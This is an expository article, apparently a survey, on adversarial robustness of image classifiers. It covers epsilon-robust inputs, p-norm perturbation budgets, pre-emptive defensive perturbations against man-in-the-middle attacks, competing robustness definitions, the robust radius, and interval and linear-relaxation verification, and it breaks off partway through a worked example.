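# Epsilon-robust classifier inputs and robustification by a bounded defensive perturbation

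## Classifiers, perturbations and the p-norms that measure them

In adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on trained models and defences against them, an ε-robust input is one that a classifier labels correctly however an attacker alters it, as long as the alteration is smaller than ε. Ordinary photographs are rarely ε-robust for an ordinary neural network. In robustification, a defender tries to make an input ε-robust by adding a small change to it before any attacker can alter it. Frosio and Kautz (2023) define both terms in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*. Moon, An and Song (2022) had already worked out much of the idea for photographs that people upload to the web, in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*. Both papers deal mainly with images, and both rely on earlier ideas about what a classifier computes,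 where its output changes, and how to measure the size of a change to an image.

### Images as points, classes as regions

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Rescaling those numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and listing them in a row turns an image of h by w pixels into a vector of 3hw values, or a point in a space with 3hw dimensions. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a point with 3,072 coordinates. Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, so the rescaled values are multiples of 1/255.

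A classifier C takes an input point and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Many networks finish with softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities or "confidence". Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so it doesn't change the predicted class.

A classifier's output depends on the differences between its class scores, or logits. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) calls the difference between two logits the pairwise margin. The classifier outputs class i exactly when the margin of i over every other class is positive. This divides the space of images into decision regions, one for each class, and the boundaries between them are the points where the two highest logits tie. These boundaries are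 flat if the logits are linear in the pixel values, but a neural network's boundaries are curved and can run very close to ordinary photographs.

An adversarial example is an input that lies near a correctly classified one but on the wrong side of a decision boundary. If x is the original input, the adversarial example is x + δ_A, where the attack perturbation δ_A lists the changes the attacker makes, one per pixel value. The attack budget ε_A is the limit on the size of δ_A. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing such inputs in image classification. They also made Inception v3, a network for large photographs, misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change too small to see. In an example from Frosio and Kautz, a classifier labels a CIFAR-10 picture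 an airplane with 69.8% confidence, and after an attack labels it a ship with 100% confidence.

How can such tiny changes do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple arithmetic. Take a score that is just a weighted sum of the n pixel values, with weights w. Adding a perturbation δ_A shifts the score by

$$w \cdot \delta_A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_{A,i}.$$

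If no single value may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest shift by raising each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. All the terms then have the same sign, and the total is εnm, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the total is about 96m. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude the typical shift is only about 1.7m. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite visible static and still fail on a faint pattern computed to fool it.

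Goodfellow and colleagues used this recipe with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The argument for using it on neural networks, which aren't linear, is only that they behave linearly enough over short distances. There is decent evidence that they do, since the same one-step attack, with the gradient of the training loss in place of w, made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. But Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the linear approximation can badly underestimate the worst attack where the scores curve sharply near x.

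### Three ways to measure a change

"Small" needs a number, and the usual choice is a p-norm. For a perturbation v with n entries it is

$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit p = ∞ the norm is simply the largest single change. The literature writes these as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A perturbation that raises one value by 0.03 and lowers another by 0.04 has an ℓ1 norm of 0.07, an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04. (Attack papers also use "ℓ0", the number of pixels or values changed, which is a count and not a true norm.)

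The points within distance ε of x form a ball around x, which is round only for p = 2. For an image with just two values, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes, and the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on its corner. With three values, they become a sphere, a cube and an octahedron. With 3,072 values, the ℓ∞ ball has 2^3072 corners, and at each of them every value has changed by ε. The ℓ1 ball has 6,144 corners, and at each of them one value has changed by ε and the rest are unchanged. A linear score always reaches its maximum over either of these balls at a corner, which largely explains why ℓ∞ attacks look like faint texture over the whole picture while ℓ1 attacks tend to make a few large specks.

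The norms constrain one another. For any v with n entries,

$$\|v\|_\infty \le \|v\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|v\|_\infty, \qquad \|v\|_2 \le \|v\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|v\|_2.$$

The left-hand inequalities become equalities when only one entry is non-zero, and the right-hand ones when all entries have the same magnitude. The factor √n appears because, if no entry exceeds ε in size, the sum of the n squares is at most nε², and its square root is at most √n·ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, a common attack budget on this dataset, permits an ℓ2 length of up to 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

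| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Every value by 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.217 | 12.0 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.739 | 96.4 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.732 | 3 |

The last two rows show how loose the conversion is. A faint pattern over the entire picture and a single pixel flipped from black to white have almost the same ℓ2 norm, but their ℓ∞ norms differ by a factor of 32. The ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, but the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside that ℓ∞ ball has a radius of 0.031. So a statement that a classifier withstands "perturbations up to ε" means very little unless p is given, and values of ε under different norms aren't comparable.

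Even with p and ε fixed, perturbations of equal norm can differ a lot. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget of three standard attacks and added a cap on how much any one value could change. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset tested on normally trained classifiers, the attacks kept at least 95% of their success under some cap of 32/255 or tighter. At the caps they selected, the median peak change fell by 80%, so large changes to individual values were mostly unnecessary. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers regularly default to p = 1, 2 or ∞ without investigating the choice. In their tests, values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly.

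### A stand-in for "too small to notice"

The original argument for measuring attacks this way was about precision. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to a perturbation whose entries are all smaller than that. This is a good argument for ℓ∞ and for very small ε, but it doesn't apply to ε = 8/255, which is eight steps of the scale.

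For larger budgets, the justification for p-norms is that an attack should be hard for people to see, and an algorithm can keep a norm small. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, add that norm-bounded attacks are easy to construct, and treat the size of the ball as a proxy for both detectability and the attacker's effort. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that used pixel p-norms in attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

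Sen and colleagues then tested that assumption on people. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks. On the cat, one perturbation changed 288 red values scattered at random and another changed 288 around the eyes, and within each perturbation every affected value moved by the same amount. At equal strength the two have the same p-norm for every p, so if any p-norm tracked perception, people should have noticed both at the same strength. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps (out of a possible 128) and the change around the eyes at 37, a difference that no p-norm can explain. Among the measures they compared, p = 3 came closest to the human data, but hardly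 anyone uses it. However, the participants could flip back to the original picture, which a real inspector often can't do.

A p-norm can overstate or understate how different two images look to people. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which people barely notice but which produces a large distance because nearly every pixel now holds its neighbour's value. Removing a few important edges can change what people see while producing only a small distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the p-norm with LPIPS, a distance that compares the internal activations a neural network produces for two images and that agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often reverse the results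 of such metrics. Researchers still use p-norms largely because they are simple to compute with and to prove things about. A bound like 8/255 is best read as a convention about which attacks count.

### A defender who moves first

In the usual setting, the defender can train the classifier to be less fragile or try to clean up images that an attacker may already have altered. Frosio and Kautz, like Moon and colleagues, instead consider images that the defender can handle before the attacker does. The image starts on a camera or a user's phone and then travels to a classifier elsewhere. The attacker intercepts and alters it on the way, which in computer security is called a man-in-the-middle attack. Moon and colleagues have social media in mind, where an interceptor could make an automatic tagging system mislabel people's pictures, and could choose insulting labels. Frosio and Kautz mention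 cars, speech systems and any device that sends its recordings to a server.

A defender who has the image x before the attacker does can add a defensive perturbation δ_D, whose p-norm stays within a defence budget ε_D, and transmit x + δ_D. The attacker intercepts this image and adds δ_A, so the classifier receives x + δ_D + δ_A. The defender tries to move the image away from nearby decision boundaries before the attacker pushes it towards one. People already perturb their own photographs for privacy, to make face recognition fail, but here the defender perturbs the image to keep the classifier correct.

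The defender must work somewhere the attacker can't reach. Frosio and Kautz assume the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence but can't modify the image before it leaves the device. Moon and colleagues also have the defender discard the original, so the attacker sees only the altered version. They distinguish a grey-box attacker, who knows the classifier but is unaware of the defence, from a white-box attacker, who knows about both and may try to guess the original and stay close to that rather than to the altered version. An attacker who changes the scene before the camera captures it, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign, acts before the defender can.

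Encryption is the obvious alternative to a defensive perturbation. Frosio and Kautz reply that schemes combining encryption with deep learning give only partial protection and depend on a secret key, but this applies to images scrambled for the network to use, not to ordinary encryption of the connection. An interceptor can't alter a picture undetected on a properly secured connection, so a defensive perturbation is useful only where some link handles the picture unencrypted.

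Bounding the attack at 8/255 also assumes that someone further along, perhaps the user looking at the posted picture, would notice a larger change. If nobody were checking, an interceptor could swap the photograph for a different one, and no perturbation added beforehand would protect against that.

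## When an input counts as ε-robust

Robustness, in the sense of Frosio and Kautz, belongs to a single input and only relative to one classifier. Write ŷ(x) for the class that a classifier C outputs at x, and t(x) for the true class of x. Their Definition 1 counts x as ε_A-robust with respect to C, in norm p, if

$$\hat{y}(x+\delta_A) = t(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta_A \text{ with } \|\delta_A\|_p < \varepsilon_A .$$

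The subscript identifies ε as the attacker's budget and can be dropped when there is no other budget. The definition involves several choices that differ in other papers.

### Definition 1, piece by piece

Whether a photograph is ε-robust depends on the network classifying it. The same photograph can be 8/255-robust for one network but not for another, and retraining a network can change whether the photograph is robust for it. The definition applies to a single image and involves no training set or average over images.

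The definition also depends on the choice of norm. The inequalities between the norms imply that an input that is ε-robust for p = ∞ is also ε-robust for p = 2 and p = 1, but ε-robustness for p = 2 guarantees only (ε/√n)-robustness for p = ∞. Frosio and Kautz state the definition for any p, but all their experiments use p = ∞.

The definition is demanding because it must hold for every perturbation smaller than ε. Suppose ε = 8/255 and the attacker has to send an ordinary 8-bit picture. Because the inequality is strict, each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to seven steps either way. That makes 15^3072 altered pictures (fewer if some values are close to 0 or 1), a number with more than 3,600 digits. Failed attacks can't prove robustness, however many there are, because a single wrong answer among the remaining pictures would disprove it. A proof therefore has to bound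 the network's scores over the whole ball at once. If no allowed perturbation works, it makes no difference whether the attacker has seen the network's weights.

A perturbation of size zero is also within the budget, so an ε-robust input must get the right answer before anyone touches it.

Moon and colleagues define an ε-robust region instead of a property of one image. The region is the set of images x for which ŷ(x') = ŷ(x) at every valid image x' within distance ε, including a distance of exactly ε. Including this boundary can matter only when classes tie, because a network's scores vary continuously with the pixel values, so a class that has the top score everywhere inside the ball has at least a tie for the top score on its surface. The restriction to valid images makes the condition slightly easier to meet than Definition 1, which as written also covers "images" with pixel values below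 0 or above 1.

The bigger difference is that the region requires only that the network give the same label throughout the ball, whether or not that label is correct. If the network labels a picture of a cat "dog" at every point of the ball, the picture belongs to the ε-robust region, but under Definition 1 it isn't ε-robust for any positive ε. Moon and colleagues add correctness in a separate definition, which requires the altered image to lie in the robust region and get the original's true class. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, calls the constant-label property arbitrary classification robustness, to distinguish it from robustness for a named class.

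### Three readings of a wrong answer

Whether an attack succeeds depends on what the classifier's new answer is compared with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three conventions in the literature. Let x' be the altered input. Under *prediction change*, the attack succeeds if ŷ(x') ≠ ŷ(x), regardless of the true class. Under *corrupted instance*, it succeeds if ŷ(x') ≠ t(x), where t(x) is the true class of the original input. Under *error region*, it succeeds if ŷ(x') ≠ t(x'), where t(x') is the true class of the altered input.

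The mislabelled cat separates prediction change from the other two. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out an extreme version in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, where a network gives the same wrong answer to everything and so passes any prediction-change test.

Suppose a classifier reads a thermometer and always reports correctly whether the temperature is above freezing. At a reading of 0.1 degrees, an attacker who can shift the reading by 0.2 degrees can flip the answer. This counts as a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition, because the classifier is also right about the new reading. Diochnos and colleagues emphasise that a perfect classifier has infinite error-region robustness, however fragile it looks under the other two definitions.

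The truth can also change while the classifier's answer stays the same. Diochnos and colleagues studied this case for rules on strings of bits, with distance measured by the number of flipped bits. Suppose the true class is "yes" exactly when five particular bits are all 1, but the learned rule requires those five and 95 others to be 1. In a random string, about half of the rule's 100 bits are 0, so an attacker needs 50 flips on average to change the rule's answer. But at most six flips are needed to make the rule wrong. Setting the five relevant bits to 1 changes the truth to "yes" while the rule still outputs "no", and a sixth flip is necessary only if the other 95 bits all happen to be 1. A textbook learning algorithm called FIND-S produces such overlong rules for many targets.

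| Case | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "dog" throughout the ball | robust | not robust | not robust |
| Perfect thermometer classifier near 0 degrees | not robust | not robust | robust |
| Overlong bit rule, typical string, up to 10 flips | robust | robust | not robust |

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree when the classifier is right about x, and the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree when the true class is the same throughout the ball. Both conditions are usually reasonable assumptions for photographs with a budget of 8/255. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, likewise say that the definitions coincide in settings such as image classification. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition as the default because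 it is the only one of the three that guarantees an actual mistake. It is hard to use in practice because, as Wang and colleagues note, true labels for the altered inputs are usually unavailable.

Definition 1 is a corrupted-instance definition because Frosio and Kautz, in their calculations, compare every score with that of the original input's true class. Moon and colleagues define their region by prediction change, but adding their correctness condition makes it a corrupted-instance definition. Both papers give the defender's altered image the true class of the original, which is fine as long as the defence doesn't change what the picture shows.

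Because the confusion persists, Liu (2026) separates the same three readings in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* and warns that papers that mix them can seem to contradict one another when they don't.

### Bounding the scores instead of the answer

Some definitions constrain the network's output scores. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four conditions. In these, f(x) is the vector of outputs at x.

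| Name | Condition at every x' within ε of x |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the true class has the highest output |
| Strong classification robustness | the true class has an output of at least η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x' − x‖ |

Classification robustness is Definition 1 with a closed ball. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because ‖x' − x‖ is at most ε. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the output to change by δ over an arbitrarily short distance. If the outputs are probabilities, strong classification robustness with η above 0.5 implies classification robustness, because no other class can reach 0.5. With η = 0.4 this implication can fail, because the true class might have probability 0.45 and a wrong class 0.50. Classification robustness doesn't imply strong classification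 robustness with η above 0.5 either, since the true class can have the highest probability at 0.40 when the others have 0.35 and 0.25.

Neither condition on the class implies either condition on the change in output, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a sloppy handwritten 7 to which the network assigns a 51% probability of being a 7. If a perturbation lowers that probability to 49%, the answer changes to 9 but the output barely changes, so classification robustness fails while standard robustness can hold. If a perturbation raises it to 91%, the answer stays the same but the output changes a lot, so only standard robustness fails.

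Their experiments found a large gap between standard robustness and classification robustness. They trained small networks on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs, then used the program Marabou to check 200 test images for each, with ε = 0.1 and p = ∞. The networks trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness on 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, but classification robustness on only 34% and 4.5%. Figures like these require checking every x'. When Casadio and colleagues only sampled altered images at random, in similar but larger networks, standard robustness held for 100% of the samples and strong classification robustness for over 98%.

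Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding the two classification conditions where possible, because an ambiguous picture ought to lie near a decision boundary. This is sensible if the aim is a well-behaved network. It is less persuasive when defending against an interceptor, because an automatic tagging system acts on the class, so a flip from 51% to 49% is enough for the interceptor to succeed.

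### The robust radius

How big can ε get before an input stops being ε-robust? Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, call the answer the robust radius. They define it for p = 2, but it works for any norm:

$$r(x) = \begin{cases} \inf\{\|x'-x\|_p : \hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x)\} & \text{if } \hat{y}(x) = t(x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The infimum is the largest distance for which no differently classified point is closer to the input than that. A differently classified point may or may not lie at exactly that distance.

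With the open ball of Definition 1, x is ε-robust exactly when ε ≤ r(x). Let ε be positive, and suppose first that C classifies x correctly. If ε ≤ r(x), every perturbation smaller than ε gives a point closer to x than r(x), which C classifies the same way as x. If ε > r(x), some perturbation smaller than ε is a successful attack, since otherwise the infimum r(x) would be at least ε. If C misclassifies x, then r(x) = 0, and the zero perturbation rules out every positive ε.

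With a closed ball, the equivalence fails at ε = r(x), where the input is robust only if no differently classified point lies at exactly that distance. Zhai and colleagues define robustness with a closed ball but count an input as robust when its radius is at least ε. This mismatch matters only if someone needs the exact boundary case.

Without the rule that misclassified inputs get a radius of zero, the formula gives a prediction-change radius, which measures only stability. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) define ε-robustness at a point this way in *Lipschitz Thinking*, and note that it makes a prediction stable but not necessarily correct. A network that is confidently wrong about an input can still have a large prediction-change radius there.

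### The radius of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier the radius has an exact formula. Imagine an image with only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and the score

$$s(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.5,$$

where a positive score means class A and anything else means class B. At x = (0.5, 0.5) the score is 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1, so the answer is A, and let A be the truth. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, where w = (3, 4). The attacker needs w·δ ≤ −1 and wants the smallest δ that achieves it.

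For p = ∞, the attacker can change each value by up to ρ, so the best attack lowers both by ρ and the score falls by 7ρ. For p = 1, the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most ρ, so the best attack lowers only x₂, which has the larger weight, and the score falls by 4ρ. For p = 2, the best attack moves the input a distance ρ in the direction opposite to w, and the score falls by 5ρ because w has length 5.

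| p | Smallest successful change | Point reached | r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | (−1/7, −1/7) | (0.357, 0.357) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| 2 | (−0.12, −0.16) | (0.38, 0.34) | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 1 | (0, −0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) | 1/4 = 0.25 |

All three points lie on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.5. The divisors 7, 5 and 4 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of w, in that order, and the general pattern is

$$r(x) = \frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

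for a correctly classified x with a positive score. Here ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights, and p = ∞ pairs with q = 1, p = 2 with itself, and p = 1 with q = ∞.

The formula follows once we know the largest drop in score that a perturbation of a given size can cause. Take p strictly between 1 and ∞, since the reasoning about the two-pixel image already covers the extremes. For positive numbers a and b, the concavity of the logarithm gives

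$$\log\!\Big(\frac{a^p}{p} + \frac{b^q}{q}\Big) \ge \frac{1}{p}\log a^p + \frac{1}{q}\log b^q = \log(ab),$$

so ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q, which also holds if a or b is zero. Now set a_i = |δ_i|/‖δ‖_p and b_i = |w_i|/‖w‖_q and add up over all the pixel values. The a_i^p sum to 1 and so do the b_i^q, which leaves

$$\sum_i a_i b_i \le \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad |w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p .$$

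This is Hölder's inequality. It becomes an equality when |δ_i| is proportional to |w_i|^{q−1} and each δ_i has the same sign as w_i, or each has the opposite sign. An attacker who picks the opposite signs lowers the score by ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p, the largest decrease possible for a perturbation of that norm. The score reaches zero when ‖δ‖_p = s(x)/‖w‖_q.

In the example, with ε = 0.18, the point is ε-robust for p = 1 and p = 2 but not for p = ∞. With ε = 0.2 and p = 2, it is ε-robust under Definition 1 but not under the definition of Moon and colleagues, because their closed ball includes the point (0.38, 0.34), where the score is zero and the answer is B. A correctly classified B point such as (0, 0), whose ℓ2 radius is 0.5, is 0.5-robust under both definitions because the line belongs to B.

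The valid pixel range can also affect the radius. At (1, 0.2) the score is 1.3, and for p = 1 the formula gives a radius of 0.325, but an attack of that size would lower x₂ to −0.125. An attacker who must send a valid image can lower x₂ only to 0 and must also lower x₁, for a total change of about 0.367.

A high score alone is not evidence of robustness. Doubling all the weights and the constant doubles the score, which makes the classifier look more confident, but it also doubles the dual norm of the weights, so the radius stays the same. Moving x away from the decision boundary does increase the radius, and this is how robustification works.

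With more than two classes, one applies the formula to the margin between the true class and each other class, using the difference of their weight vectors, and takes the smallest result. Brau and colleagues mention that linear classifiers always have a provable distance to the boundary, but it may be too small for the input to be ε-robust.

### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

The robustness described so far concerns one input at a time and is called local robustness. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) notes the drawback that a designer has to treat every possible input separately, and that robustness around some inputs does not carry over to unseen ones. A classifier would be globally robust if every input were ε-robust.

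No classifier that uses at least two classes can be ε-robust at every point of a continuous input space. If point a has answer A and point b has a different answer B, we can place a row of points along the straight line from a to b, each less than ε from the next. If every point in the row were ε-robust, each would have the same answer as its neighbour, so a and b would have the same answer. Since their answers differ, at least one point in the row isn't ε-robust. The same argument works for 8-bit images with steps of 1/255 per value, which rules out global robustness in the ℓ∞ norm for any ε above 1/255.

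*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) raises this as a general objection to robustness claims. In one example, a standard software package trains a linear classifier on five numbers, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The classifier gets all five right, but its threshold is about 0.6946, so the training point 0.7 has a radius of only 0.005.

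If ties count as either answer, a classifier that predicts both classes can be ε-robust at every point. Wurm describes one on the real line whose two scores are equal from −1/2 to 1/2, with one class ahead on the left and the other on the right. Every point then has a class that is at least tied for first place everywhere within 1/2 of it. Wurm considers such functions very artificial and unlikely to result from ordinary training. Global versions of standard and Lipschitz robustness make sense because scores, unlike classes, can change gradually.

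The walk between a and b doesn't rule out classifiers that are robust wherever it matters. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an output meaning "not certified", and allows two nearby points to get different outputs if one of those outputs is "not certified". Ideally, only inputs unlike any real data would get that output. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* requires robustness only at inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence.

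Whether an input can be ε-robust also depends on the data. Two images with different true classes can both be ε-robust only if they are at least 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and have to receive both labels. For some theoretical distributions, almost no input is robust. Diochnos and colleagues proved that when inputs are random strings of n bits, an attacker can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50% with about 1.17√n flips, or about 117 when n is 10,000. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended this kind of result to a broad family of distributions, but neither result covers natural images.

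A defender who can alter an image beforehand only needs each image to have an ε-robust point nearby, which is a much weaker requirement than global robustness. A classifier can have many ε-robust points even if its boundaries are as fragile as any other classifier's.

### Averaging over a test set

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* replaces the requirement of robustness at every input with the probability that robustness fails for an input drawn from a given distribution.

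 That 2024 paper calls this probability the robustness risk. Most papers report the complement, robust accuracy, which Brau and colleagues define as the probability that a classifier is both correct and ε-robust at a random input. On a test set of N inputs it is the share whose radius reaches ε:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i) \ge \varepsilon\big],$$

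where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose ten test images have ℓ∞ radii of 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 20, in units of 1/255. The classifier is right about nine of them, so its ordinary accuracy is 90%. At ε = 4/255 its robust accuracy is 70%, and at 8/255 it is 50%. Zhai and colleagues split the remaining error into two parts. At 8/255, 10% of the images are wrong from the start and 40% are right but too close to a boundary.

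The average doesn't reflect how far each image's radius is from ε. An image with a radius of 7/255 counts the same as one that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and raising a radius from 8/255 to 20/255 doesn't change the average. Wang and colleagues object to this for applications without an attacker. They imagine a network for medical scans that is fully robust on 80% of images but is often fooled by random noise on the rest. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it is fully robust on far fewer images. The worst case is the right measure when an interceptor chooses the perturbation.

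Published figures for neural networks are nearly always bounds on robust accuracy, because computing r(x) exactly is too hard for networks of a useful size. Attacks give an upper bound because they can miss perturbations that cause misclassification, while proofs give a lower bound because they can fail for images that are robust. An image that withstands every known attack but has no proof of robustness may or may not be robust.

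## Proving that an input is ε-robust

One can look for an attack or a proof to find out whether an image is ε-robust. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the bound changes the classifier's answer, so it shows that the image is robust if that answer is correct. For many images, people have found neither an attack nor a proof.

### When neither search succeeds

Attacks are usually sought with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixel values slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss and moves the result back into the ball if it has left. PGD can get stuck at a point that the network classifies correctly even though it misclassifies another point in the ball. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed search shows only that a specific attack found nothing.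 They cite several defences that seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack.

A failed proof is just as inconclusive, because most verification programs reason about a larger set of outputs than the network can produce. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two classes, A and B. B's score exceeds A's by at least 0.1 at every point of that square, so the network is robust there. But a verifier that encloses all possible values of the hidden layer in a single symmetric polygon can't prove this, because after the last layer the enclosure contains a point where both classes score 1.2, which no input produces. If the verifier instead uses two smaller polygons, one for the inputs that switch a certain neuron on and one for the rest, that point is excluded and the proof succeeds.

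Attacks and verifiers can give very different bounds on a network's robust accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. It classified 73.26% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, but a verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. On this evidence, the network's robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between 1% and 73%. De Palma trained a second network to be easy to verify. It classified 70.71% correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images. The second network is slightly less accurate under known attacks, but there is much less uncertainty about its accuracy under unknown ones.

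### The cost of an exact answer

Most networks in this literature alternate weighted sums with the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. If we knew which ReLUs were on, the network would be linear and finding its worst margin would be easy. But a perturbation can switch ReLUs on or off, and if it can switch n of them, there are up to 2^n combinations to check.

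Brau and colleagues report that Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a successful attack exists. Anyone can check a proposed attack quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that works for every network and gives a short, checkable proof when no attack exists. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be fast to verify.

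A sound verifier never certifies a non-robust input. A complete verifier also eventually reaches an answer for every input, while an incomplete one may return "unknown". In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found no complete method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Current programs combine both approaches. They compute quick, incomplete bounds first and split the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose.

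### Intervals and lines on a small network

Suppose a network takes a single number x and gives class A the score ReLU(x + 1) and class B the score ReLU(x). The margin of A over B is

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

Let x = 0.5, let A be the true class, and let ε = 0.6, so the altered input x' lies between −0.1 and 1.1. The margin is 1 when x' is positive, and x' + 1 when x' is between −0.1 and 0. Its minimum is 0.9, at x' = −0.1, so the input is 0.6-robust. The question is whether a verifier can prove this without checking every x'.

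Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in the network with a range and computes the ranges layer by layer:

1. The input x' lies in [−0.1, 1.1].
2. The first neuron receives x' + 1, which lies in [0.9, 2.1]. The second receives x' itself.
3. After the ReLUs, the ranges are [0.9, 2.1] and [0, 1.1].
4. The margin is at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

A negative bound is inconclusive, so IBP fails here. It subtracts B's score at x' = 1.1 from A's score at x' = −0.1, but x' cannot have both values at once. Such errors build up from layer to layer in a deep network. In this example, IBP proves robustness only for ε below 0.5, although the true robust radius is 1.5 (the two scores tie at x = −1).

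Linear relaxation, the method behind a program called CROWN, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input:

1. The first neuron always receives a positive number, so its output is exactly x' + 1.
2. The second receives a number between l = −0.1 and u = 1.1. On that range the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x') \le \frac{u\,(x'-l)}{u-l} = \frac{11}{12}\,(x'+0.1).$$

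3. Subtracting this line from the first neuron's output gives

$$m(x') \ge x' + 1 - \frac{11}{12}(x'+0.1) = \frac{x'}{12} + \frac{109}{120}.$$

4. The right-hand side increases with x', so it is smallest at x' = −0.1, where it equals 0.9.

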